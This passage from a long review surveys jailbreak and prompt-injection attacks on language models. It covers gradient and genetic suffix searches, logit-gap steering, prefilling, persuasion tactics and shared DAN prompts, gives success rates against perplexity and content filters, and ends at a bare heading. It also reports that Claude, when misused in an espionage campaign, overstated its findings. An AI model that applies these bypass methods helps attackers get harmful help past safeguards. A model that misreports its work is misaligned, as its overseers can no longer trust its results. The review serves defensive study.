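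The team at Google DeepMind compared three ways of writing the hidden text. Beam Search starts with a plain instruction, adds random tokens and keeps those that make the theft more likely, which produces gibberish much as GCG does. Actor Critic and TAP use language models to write and revise instructions in ordinary language. On Gemini 1.5, with the filter set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the results were:

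| Attack | Flagged on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Flagged on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (gibberish) | 75% | 69% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 0% | 0% |
| TAP (readable) | 0% | 0% |

This is close to the comparison that the detection argument needs, because it tests several attacks against one detector at one false-alarm rate. It supports the claim that perplexity filters miss readable text. But in Shi and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.0, again at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best text that Beam Search found still worked 97.8% of the time with the filter on, and the best TAP text worked 99.8% of the time. An attacker can generate several gibberish strings, discard those that the filter catches and send one that gets through, so even a filter that blocks three-quarters of them may provide little protection.

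The filter's flagging rates probably carry over to jailbreaks better than the success rates do, because perplexity depends on the text and the model that scores it, not on who sent it. But the harmless examples were all emails, and people also send chatbots code, lists and fragments, so a filter set for email could wrongly flag more messages in a chat. The success rates are less comparable because the model had to carry out one exact action, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests might not classify sending an email as harmful.

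Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of these attacks paired with safe responses, then ran new attacks against it. In the email test, Beam Search's success rate fell from 74.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5, while TAP's fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. In a calendar test that used a tool left out of the training data, Beam Search fell from 98.6% to zero, but TAP fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably limited the gains against natural-language attacks. This is better evidence than the filter results that readable attacks are harder to stop, because the difference remained after Google trained the model itself to resist both kinds.

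### False alarms in a million prompts

Even a filter that recognises every attack can be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose that a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks, and that its filter flags 1% of normal text. The other 999,900 prompts produce about 10,000 false alarms. If the filter also catches all 100 attacks, only about one flag in 101 is real. The general formula is

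share of flags that are attacks = (A × d) / (A × d + N × f)

where A is the number of attacks, d the share of them that the filter catches, N the number of ordinary prompts and f the share of those that it flags. If half of the attacks are readable and the filter misses them, d falls to 0.5 and only one flag in about 200 is real. For half the flags to be real when the filter catches every attack, f would have to be about 0.01%.

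The figure of 100 attacks is only an illustration, but published false-alarm rates vary enough to change the result greatly. The service would have about 89,000 false alarms at the 8.9% rate that Jain and colleagues measured for their windowed filter, but about 400 at the 0.04% rate that NVIDIA reports.

The lower figure may not hold for a service with users around the world. NVIDIA says its filters are meant only for English and raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code. Boreiko and colleagues tested their filter, built from mostly English text, on 300 requests and their translations. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German versions, 69% of the Finnish ones, and none of the Chinese or Korean ones. A single threshold would therefore burden some users far more than others.

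The damage from a false alarm also depends on what the service does next. If it refuses the prompt, 10,000 people get no answer. If it sends the prompt to a slower and more accurate check, they may notice nothing. Anthropic's newer classifiers take the second approach. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a summary of the system, says that the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, which would be 55,000 in a million. The system as a whole refuses only 0.05%, or about 500.

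### What deployed systems check

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers respond mainly to the subject of an exchange. They are the best-documented defence of a large commercial model and have a much lower false-alarm rate than the perplexity filters of 2023. Even the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did not cause a statistically significant rise in refusals on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts against the newer system, testers found no single attack that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

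Perplexity filters exist outside research. NVIDIA's toolkit includes one that companies can switch on, and Boreiko and colleagues cite it as a measure recommended for production use. The same toolkit offers a classifier trained on embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as well as its form. Google tested perplexity as one of several baseline defences for Gemini. Large providers do not disclose all their defences, so some may use a perplexity check alongside other measures, but there is no good evidence that any of them depends on one.

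If deployed services don't filter by perplexity, the ability of readable prompts to pass such filters is little evidence of the danger to those services. It matters more whether the prompts also pass classifiers that assess content, and the evidence on that is mixed. *JailbreakBench* reports that Erase-and-Check nearly eliminated both readable attacks on Vicuna but left GCG with a 17% success rate, the reverse of the perplexity result. Llama Guard, the classifier it used, could presumably detect a harmful request more easily when no gibberish surrounded it. Pratap and colleagues, however, found almost no benefit from Erase-and-Check against their public jailbreaks, which succeeded 13.2% of the time on average, compared with 13.3% with no defence. They argue that role-play prompts spread their harmful intent throughout the text, so deleting the end does not make it easier to detect.

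*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) compared the two kinds of filter on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using three attacks in which a language model writes readable prompts. The figures are the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

| Attack | No filter | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard on prompts | Llama Guard on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57 | 57 | 32 | 24 |
| TAP | 76 | 76 | 33 | 23 |
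| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45 | 45 | 10 | 10 |

A classifier that read the content of the prompt stopped between 44% and 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It did at least as well when it read the reply. An innocent-looking prompt helps an attacker less when the classifier reads the reply, because a useful answer to a harmful request usually has to contain the harmful material.

Google's most effective defence gave a classifier only the user's request and the action Gemini was about to take, without the attacker's text. An attempt to send an email therefore looked suspicious after a request for a summary. Even after the attackers adapted to this defence, their best text succeeded only 3% of the time. The method suits planted instructions better than jailbreaks, because the person who sends a jailbreak wants the harmful answer. For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent is checking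 the model's reply, a test that depends less on the prompt's wording.

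## AutoDAN and other readable prompts found by optimisation

Perplexity filters work well against gibberish, which gives attackers a reason to make their optimisers produce readable prose. Jain and colleagues had little success when they added a fluency penalty to the original suffix search. In October 2023, two separate teams published methods that did better, both named AutoDAN after the handwritten DAN prompt. One method writes new text using gradients, and the other uses a genetic algorithm to vary prompts that people had already written.

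### Building a suffix one token at a time

The original search starts with a suffix of fixed length and swaps tokens anywhere in it. Zhu and colleagues argue that this rarely produces readable text, because changing a word early in a sentence can change the meaning of everything after it. Their AutoDAN generates text from left to right, as a language model does, and finalises each token before moving to the next.

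Each candidate for the next token gets a score with two terms. If r is the harmful request, s the suffix so far, v the candidate and t the agreeing opening that the attacker wants, then

score(v) = w × log p(t | r, s, v) + log p(v | r, s)

The first term is higher when the candidate makes the agreeing reply more likely, and the second is higher when the candidate continues the text naturally. The weight w sets the balance between them.

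Like GCG, AutoDAN uses the gradient to shortlist candidate tokens, but it adds the fluency term to the estimate. It then calculates exact scores for the shortlist and picks a token at random, favouring high scores. Fluency has to count at both stages because a shortlist based on compliance alone contains almost no readable tokens.

Adding the compliance and fluency terms together lets their balance change with the grammar. Many words can follow "by", so the compliance term largely decides which one the algorithm chooses. After "by inject", almost the only natural continuation is "ing", and its advantage in fluency outweighs any gain in compliance from another token.

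Zhu and colleagues fitted suffixes to 25 harmful requests and tested them on 25 others. Their filter used Vicuna-13B to score the suffix alone, with a threshold of 884. That threshold already misclassified 10% of more than 20,000 normal user prompts. The results on Vicuna-7B, averaged over five runs, were:

| Method | Suffix perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
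| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The median perplexity of the user prompts was 126, so AutoDAN's suffixes were more predictable than most of those prompts. The filter would have had to reject over 90% of normal prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. The penalised version of GCG did better on two other models, with success rates after filtering of 69.6% on Guanaco-7B and 78.7% on Pythia-12B. But those models were easy targets, answering 28% and 84% of the requests with no suffix.

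The algorithm had no example jailbreaks to copy, but many of its suffixes used strategies familiar from handwritten ones. Some moved the request into a fictional world, a foreign language or a programming task. Others gave many detailed instructions about the format of the answer.

These suffixes also transferred better than gibberish. Zhu and colleagues computed them on Vicuna-7B alone and sent them to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure service, which filtered both prompts and replies. AutoDAN got through every stage 58.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 28.9% on GPT-4, compared with 12.8% and zero for GCG. The prompt filter let through only 79.4% of AutoDAN's prompts, compared with 90% of GCG's, but AutoDAN did better overall because its suffixes worked more often on the models themselves.

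### Breeding variations on a handwritten prompt

The other AutoDAN, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), is a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. It starts with a handwritten DAN prompt, which a language model rewords to create a varied population. The algorithm scores each version by how likely it makes the target model to begin its reply by agreeing. It keeps the best versions unchanged, swaps sentences between the others and has them reworded again. It also replaces words with near-synonyms that appear in high-scoring prompts. It uses no gradients, but it needs the target model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat user can't see.

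On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the handwritten prompt succeeded 2.3% of the time and had an average perplexity of 23, as scored by GPT-2. GCG succeeded 45.4% of the time with an average perplexity of 1,028, and this AutoDAN 60.8% with 54. The search made a human prompt far more effective while keeping it much closer to ordinary prose than a GCG suffix. AutoDAN's prompts for Llama-2 also worked on GPT-3.5 for 65.8% of requests, compared with 16.5% for GCG.

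Much of this success depended on the human-written starting prompt. A basic version of the algorithm reached a 41.5% success rate on Llama-2 when it started from DAN, but only 27.3% when it started from a plain instruction to answer every question. A search took about 12 minutes per request on a data-centre graphics processor, so someone would still need technical skill to produce a new prompt this way.

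Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2 without a system prompt and acknowledged that their method did poorly with a strong one. Boreiko and colleagues later included a protective system prompt in their comparison, and the method's success rate on Llama-2-7B fell to 1%, although they also used stricter scoring.

### Five attacks under one fluency limit

Attack papers usually differ in their models, requests and measures of fluency, so their success rates are hard to compare. Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on the same 300 harmful requests and ten open models. Under their n-gram threat model, an attack counts only if every stretch of eight tokens stays below their limit on token-pair perplexity. They tested each attack as published and again after adapting it to the limit. The figures are average success rates in per cent.

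| Attack | How it produces the prompt | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Handwritten template with a searched suffix | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | Suffix found with gradients | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | Genetic search from a handwritten prompt | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 13 | 13 | 13 |
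| BEAST | Suffix sampled from the target model's own predictions | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Random search did much better than the other attacks, even though it lost seven percentage points under the limit. GCG lost four points, AutoDAN three, and the other two attacks almost none. Boreiko and colleagues argue from these figures that adapted attacks beat those designed to be fluent.

That conclusion is based mainly on results from random search. After adaptation, GCG scored only five points higher than AutoDAN on average, and AutoDAN did better on four of the ten models. Random search uses no gradients. Its suffix also sits inside a handwritten template, so its success is not evidence that gibberish works better than human writing.

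The comparison also measures computing effort by counting the arithmetic operations each attack needs. The attacks were not held to the same limit, because each kept its own rule for when to stop. The count also excludes the effort of writing material in advance, which favours random search and AutoDAN. With that caveat, fluency took little extra computation. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, satisfying the n-gram filter raised the median computation needed for random search by about half.

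The text that passed the filter was still unreadable. The adapted suffixes for Llama-2-7B had a median n-gram perplexity of 36,045, just under the limit of 38,276. Their median perplexity under Llama-2 itself was 56,338, down from 784,487 before adaptation but still very high. A published sample uses mostly common English words in an order that makes no sense. The optimiser only has to bring perplexity below the limit, and this limit is high enough to admit unreadable text.

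Safety training may also lead optimisers to produce more natural text. On Llama-3.1-8B, random search favoured common token pairs even without a filter, and Boreiko and colleagues suspect that the developers trained this model to resist gibberish. The adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time on this model, compared with 63% on the older Llama-2-7B.

### Logit-gap steering

A later method finds fluent suffixes much faster. Before writing its first token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measure how strongly a model leans towards refusal at that point:

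gap = highest logit of any refusing token − highest logit of any agreeing token

A suffix that brings the gap to zero or below makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. The search considers only tokens that are likely under the model at that point, usually fewer than 100, and assembles the ones that shrink the gap most. Other versions work with whole phrases. The resulting suffixes often resemble the polite sentences that open a chatbot's answers.

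The method needs no gradients and finds eight suffixes in about two minutes on one data-centre processor. A single search with the original GCG took about five hours, although a newer implementation narrows the difference considerably. Li and Liu searched for suffixes on models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, then used the same suffixes on larger models from the same families, with up to 72 billion parameters.

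They compared three sets of eight suffixes on 520 requests, adding an agreeing opening to each suffix. A request counted as a success if any of the eight worked. These are average success rates across 13 open models, in per cent:

| Suffixes | Typical perplexity | No filter | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard 3 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 18,000 to 690,000 | 64.7 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Logit-gap steering | Mostly 18 to 42 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 17.5 |
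| Random characters | 871 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 |

The perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%. However, the random characters in the bottom row passed almost as easily as the fluent suffixes, because the filter scored the whole prompt against a threshold of 1,000. The filter therefore separated GCG's extreme strings from everything else, without distinguishing readable text from unreadable text. GCG's result also depended on the scoring model, as 13.9% of requests still succeeded when GPT-2 calculated the perplexity.

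Fluency did not make individual suffixes more effective either. With one attempt each, all three kinds succeeded about 31% of the time. Logit-gap steering did better than the others over eight attempts because its suffixes tended to fail on different requests. Llama Guard 3 blocked between 52% and 56% of replies for each kind.

There is little evidence that these suffixes threaten leading commercial models. When Li and Liu tried them on Claude Haiku 4.5, they succeeded 5.4% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.0% for an agreeing opening alone. Searching on such a model directly is difficult because the method needs scores for the full vocabulary, and commercial interfaces reveal at most a few of them. Developers of open models may be able to train the weakness away. After Li and Liu trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four of the suffixes, four others succeeded only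 1.5% of the time. The same training failed on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, where the four others succeeded 63.8% of the time.

### Fluent to a model, readable to a person

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is only loosely related to its meaning. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the perplexity under GPT-2 is 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo leaves the meaning intact but raises the score far more than reversing the opinion does. In a set of sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage made up of repetitions had one of the two lowest scores, and a short, correct sentence containing an unusual word had the highest.

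*FLRT* (2024) reports that a penalty on perplexity produced attacks that the target model scored as fluent but that looked nonsensical to people. Repeating tokens was one way to get low perplexity. *FLRT* therefore penalised repetition and scored the text with two or three models at once, since nonsense that one model scores as fluent is less likely to get a fluent score from all of them.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) note in *BayesPrompt* that earlier optimised prompts were either effective but unintelligible or fluent but unrelated to the task. They tested algorithms on harmless trivia, using them to reconstruct a question from its answer. Adding a fluency term to GCG still left its questions noticeably less natural than real ones. Their own method used the same combined objective but started from a fluent question and edited it with tokens that a language model proposed, and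 its text came closest to the real questions. The search method therefore matters as well as the objective, which may be why AutoDAN, which writes from left to right, did so much better than GCG with a fluency penalty.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) argues that attacks which rewrite a request in natural language tend to dilute its harmful intent, so the model may comply but answer a milder question than the attacker intended.

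Few papers test whether people can read the prompts. *GASP* surveyed 52 participants, mostly university students, who compared prompts from four methods without knowing which method produced each one. It reports that 79% found its own prompts easiest to read and 16% chose those of a similar method, AdvPrompter. Participants more often found prompts from GCG and from Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN hard to interpret, and more often flagged them as suspicious. AutoDAN's prompts have low perplexity and are derived from human writing, so neither property guarantees that a prompt looks innocent. The survey was small, and the researchers ran it on their own method and included no ordinary prompts for comparison.

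*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), an older study of attacks that swap words in ordinary sentences, gives clearer evidence that people suspect texts whose meaning is unclear. People rated the altered texts 2.60 out of 4 for clarity, against 3.44 for the originals. They suspected computer alteration in 87% of the least clear texts and 26% of the clearest.

Gibberish prompts aren't always completely opaque. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined machine-generated prompts for six language models and found that experts could reliably pick out the most influential tokens. The last token was often intelligible, and others had at least a loose connection with the model's output. Some of the rest were filler that the researchers could replace or delete.

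Low perplexity is enough to get a fluent suffix past a perplexity filter. Fluency also removes a sign of tampering, but it helps much less against a human reviewer, because Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN and logit-gap steering both leave the harmful request in plain words at the front of the prompt. Das and colleagues at least try to disguise the request itself in their film-based prompts, and their argument about human reviewers requires this kind of readability.

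If a role-play prompt or a suffix that sets the request in a fictional world stops working, a user can reword it. A string of polite phrases from logit-gap steering is just as easy to read, but its meaning gives little clue to why it works or how to repair it. In that respect it is more like a gibberish suffix than a handwritten jailbreak.

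## Prompts that ordinary users write or copy

Anyone who can read a role-play prompt can try to write another, though it may not work. The best evidence on whether people without technical training can jailbreak a model dates from 2023 and early 2024, when ChatGPT was new and users shared prompts openly. Tests from 2026 show that some models are still easy to jailbreak, while others have become much harder.

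### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. The team counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' own labels.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that most contributors were amateurs. Twenty-eight accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active refined and shared 36 over 250 days. Readers probably far outnumbered writers. The Reddit forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,000 members, but the jailbreaks collected there came from only 183 accounts. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, so copying one took much less effort than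 writing one.

The team tested 55 prompts from the 11 most common families by combining each with 390 forbidden questions. GPT-3.5 answered questions about illegal activities 5.3% of the time when asked directly, 51.7% of the time on average with a jailbreak, and every time with the best prompt. Across all 13 topics, the average rose only from 41.0% to 68.5%, because the model often answered questions on some topics, such as legal advice and political campaigning, without a jailbreak.

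Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. The prompts worked almost as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version. On the November version, their average success rate fell to 10.3%, and the best prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time.

The model still answered about 41% of the questions when asked directly, so it had not become stricter about their content. But it now refused even to add one and one when the request included one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which must have responded to the wording of the prompts.

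Rewording the prompts sometimes got past this safeguard. Translating them into Chinese and back raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 60.0%, and random typing errors in a tenth of the words raised it to 85.7%. Finding a version that worked better than the original usually took fewer than ten tries. The team used software, but anyone could make similar changes by hand. This is direct evidence that users can repair a readable prompt after a company blocks it, although few of the repaired prompts were as reliable as the originals had been in March.

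Some users also tried to keep companies from learning about their prompts. Members of one Discord group asked others not to post a family of jailbreaks publicly, and the prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. Secrecy may keep a prompt working longer, but it also limits how many people can copy it.

### Novices and experts on the same task

A forum archive contains the prompts that people chose to share, so it reveals little about how often beginners fail. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) watched 92 people attempt the same jailbreak. All of them had used ChatGPT before, and nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and the researchers recruited equal numbers of "novices" (5 or less) and "experts" (6 or more).

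Participants tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They had unlimited attempts and could stop whenever they liked. They received an explanation of jailbreaking but no examples. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. The task required only ordinary chat messages, with no code or special settings.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply typing the forbidden request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and the model refused every time. Twenty-one of the novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these also failed. Many then invented their own ways to disguise the request. One approach, which presented the request as a way of protecting people, was missing from the researchers' catalogue of 448 known jailbreaks, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed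 answer.

Yu and colleagues conclude that users often succeeded regardless of expertise, but their results show that expertise helped. Experts more often obtained detailed stories and succeeded in several different ways, while some novices never got an answer. Participants rated their own expertise, so the "experts" were not necessarily specialists, and a comparison with professional testers might have shown a larger gap.

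Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, although with 46 people in each condition the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also built a program in which one language model reworded 766 of the participants' failed prompts, up to 100 times each, and 729 eventually worked.

The study shows that beginners could jailbreak a popular chatbot of the time without instruction, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous requests. A user can easily judge the quality of a fake news story, which takes no specialist knowledge to write, but a beginner who asks for help with a complex chemical process may not notice that the answer is wrong.

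### Ordinary persuasion

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study from the Wharton School, tested whether persuasion tactics that work on people also work on language models. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user or to explain how to make restricted substances. Adding a persuasion tactic raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

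The main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each request asked how to make one of six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. For each of seven tactics, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. They ran every combination of model, substance, tactic and prompt type 500 times, totalling 126,000 conversations. A language model rated the replies, and its ratings agreed well with two people's ratings.

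Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. The table shows the average for each tactic, in per cent.

| Tactic | What the persuasive version added | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47 | 83 |
| Social proof | A claim that others commonly ask | 57 | 76 |
| Scarcity | A hint that time is running out | 54 | 63 |
| Unity | A family tie to the person asking | 23 | 45 |
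| Authority | A famous scientist as the person asking | 25 | 35 |
| Reciprocity | A sign of effort on the model's behalf | 24 | 31 |
| Liking | Praise | 19 | 26 |

All three models complied more often with every tactic, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues think the effect was smaller than in the preliminary study because the newer models reason and the earlier request for an insult was easier. The models' reasoning sometimes included statements that the user was trying to flatter them.

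Lennart Meincke, who led the research, told Penn Today that people can bypass protections "with basic persuasion techniques". The experiment only partly supports this. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and did not test whether untrained people would think of effective ones. They also chose substances for which the models only sometimes refused, so the results may not apply to requests that a model almost always refuses, such as help with a biological weapon.

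A user might have done better with some of these requests by asking directly. The experiment measures the effect of adding persuasion to otherwise similar prompts, but in the published example for commitment, the control was the plain question. If the researchers used the same wording for every substance, the models answered a plain question 47% of the time, more often than they answered the persuasive prompts for unity, authority, reciprocity or liking.

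### DeepSeek, Kimi and the start of the answer

More recent tests have covered more dangerous requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The testers asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the model refused every direct request. They then tried three attacks that they thought people with little skill could use.

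| Attack | Text the attacker has to control | Estimated effort | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that imitates a developer's test mode | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authorisation | User's message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A fake safety check at the start of the model's answer | User's message, system prompt and start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

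No attack fell below 98% in any subject. The public jailbreak is the best recent evidence that copying a prompt can be enough to jailbreak a model. Someone had posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. In 2023 OpenAI had blocked most of the popular jailbreaks within months, but DeepSeek evidently had not blocked this one. Even if DeepSeek blocks it on its own service, nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded.

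All three attacks used DeepSeek's official API, which lets software send text to the model and requires an account and either a little code or a ready-made program. The public jailbreak needs only the user's message, so someone could also paste it into a chat window, but a chat service can add instructions and filters that the API lacks. The other two attacks rely on settings that chat users normally can't change. The effort estimates come from specialists, who did not test whether beginners could carry out the attacks.

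The third attack is called prefilling. The attacker writes the first part of the answer, and the model continues from there:

next token ~ p( · | request, opening written by the attacker)

The gradient search of 2023 ran for hundreds of steps, looking for a suffix that would make the model likely to begin by agreeing. An attacker who can prefill the answer can write the agreement directly. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse in its first few words, which prefilling skips.

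FAR.AI found the same weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and planned to publish its weights. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its answer. They used the same short text every time, so an attacker would not need to adapt it to each request.

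The text may be short and simple, but an ordinary chat window has nowhere to enter it. Moonshot AI calls the feature Partial Mode and documents it for developers who want an answer in a fixed format or a consistent fictional character. Its example is a short program that uses an access key. Someone could instead run the published weights, but AsiaOne puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A novice would therefore probably need an API or another company's hosted copy.

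Prefilling works on many other open models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 models from six developers. With five attempts per request, the best kind succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

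The GPT-OSS result illustrates how much the interface matters. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer telling a customer that OpenAI had no plans to allow prefilling. OpenAI can keep prefilling out of its own API, but people can still use it on a model whose weights they have downloaded.

### The same attacks on stronger defences

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran one set of attacks against four commercial models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the team broke known jailbreaks into components and built a program to recombine them. The team sent several hundred thousand prompts and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It also estimated how much an attacker using the same program would have to spend to find a universal attack.

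xAI's Grok 4.5 was the weakest. Finding an attack that worked in every subject cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave way for less than $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the price for Grok.

Some of the working components came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. But a strong model can resist prompts that anyone can copy. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models. The dollar figures measure the cost of finding an attack with FAR.AI's program, and the team deliberately left out some known attacks.

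Another test from the same month had less reassuring results for the leading companies. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages. They gradually steered the conversation around the models' restrictions, with success rates of up to 88%. The method needs no developer features and resembles the commitment tactic in the Wharton study. A participant in Yu and colleagues' study had suggested the same approach, but it failed when the researchers tried it on GPT-3.5.

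The two results can both be right. FAR.AI looked for a single reusable attack that would get answers across most of a subject, while Cisco's researchers could adapt each conversation to the model's replies. Information about biological weapons can also range from general background to practical instructions. Cisco's result is a reason not to assume any model is immune to readable attacks, but it doesn't show that a novice could get dangerous help from the best-defended models.

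Weakly safeguarded models sometimes comply with harmful requests without a jailbreak. A joint US and UK government evaluation of Kimi K3, published by the US standards agency NIST, found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits. Differences between companies also depend on the subject. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's had become more willing.

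### Readable prompts or weak targets

How easily someone can jailbreak a model depends heavily on how well it is defended. The clearest evidence comes from trying the same prompts on different targets. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the average success rate of the popular jailbreaks fell from 67.1% to 10.3%, although they were as easy to read and paste as before. The same set of attacks from FAR.AI easily broke Grok 4.5 but failed to produce a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

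Gibberish is as easy to paste as prose, so for someone copying a jailbreak, readability matters less than whether the same text works on many requests. The DeepSeek jailbreak and the Kimi opening both worked on many, while many optimised suffixes work on only a small share.

Readable prompts have a clearer advantage when there is nothing to copy or when the copied text has stopped working. The novices who jailbroke GPT-3.5 could find a new way to disguise a request in a few minutes, without model weights or a search program. Rewording also made some blocked prompts from 2023 work again. Both results come from old models, however, and rewording would be less effective against a safeguard that detects the harmful subject of a request than against one that detects a popular prompt.

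An attacker who fails on a strong model can move to a weaker one, so the easiest capable target matters more than the average one. The weaker model may give less useful help, however. In the government evaluation, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable US models completed 28.5.

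## What recorded cases of misuse relied on

The tests described so far show which attacks can work. The best public evidence of which attacks spies and criminals use comes from AI companies' reports on banned accounts. In the cases below, the attackers mostly used ordinary language to mislead a model about who they were or what the work was for.

### Posing as security testers

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main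 steps.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators deceived it. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instances could not see the wider plan.

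The deception worked long enough for the group to steal data. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, extracting account details and sorting them by intelligence value. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results carefully.

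This method required no model weights or search algorithm, but the group had to plan the work and build software that assigned the tasks, tracked the results and connected Claude to hacking tools. A novice who copied only the cover story would have gained much less.

The cover story got past Claude's refusals, and innocent wording concealed the purpose of individual requests. But the wording could not hide the sustained activity, which peaked at several requests per second and eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

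### False pretexts and copied prompts

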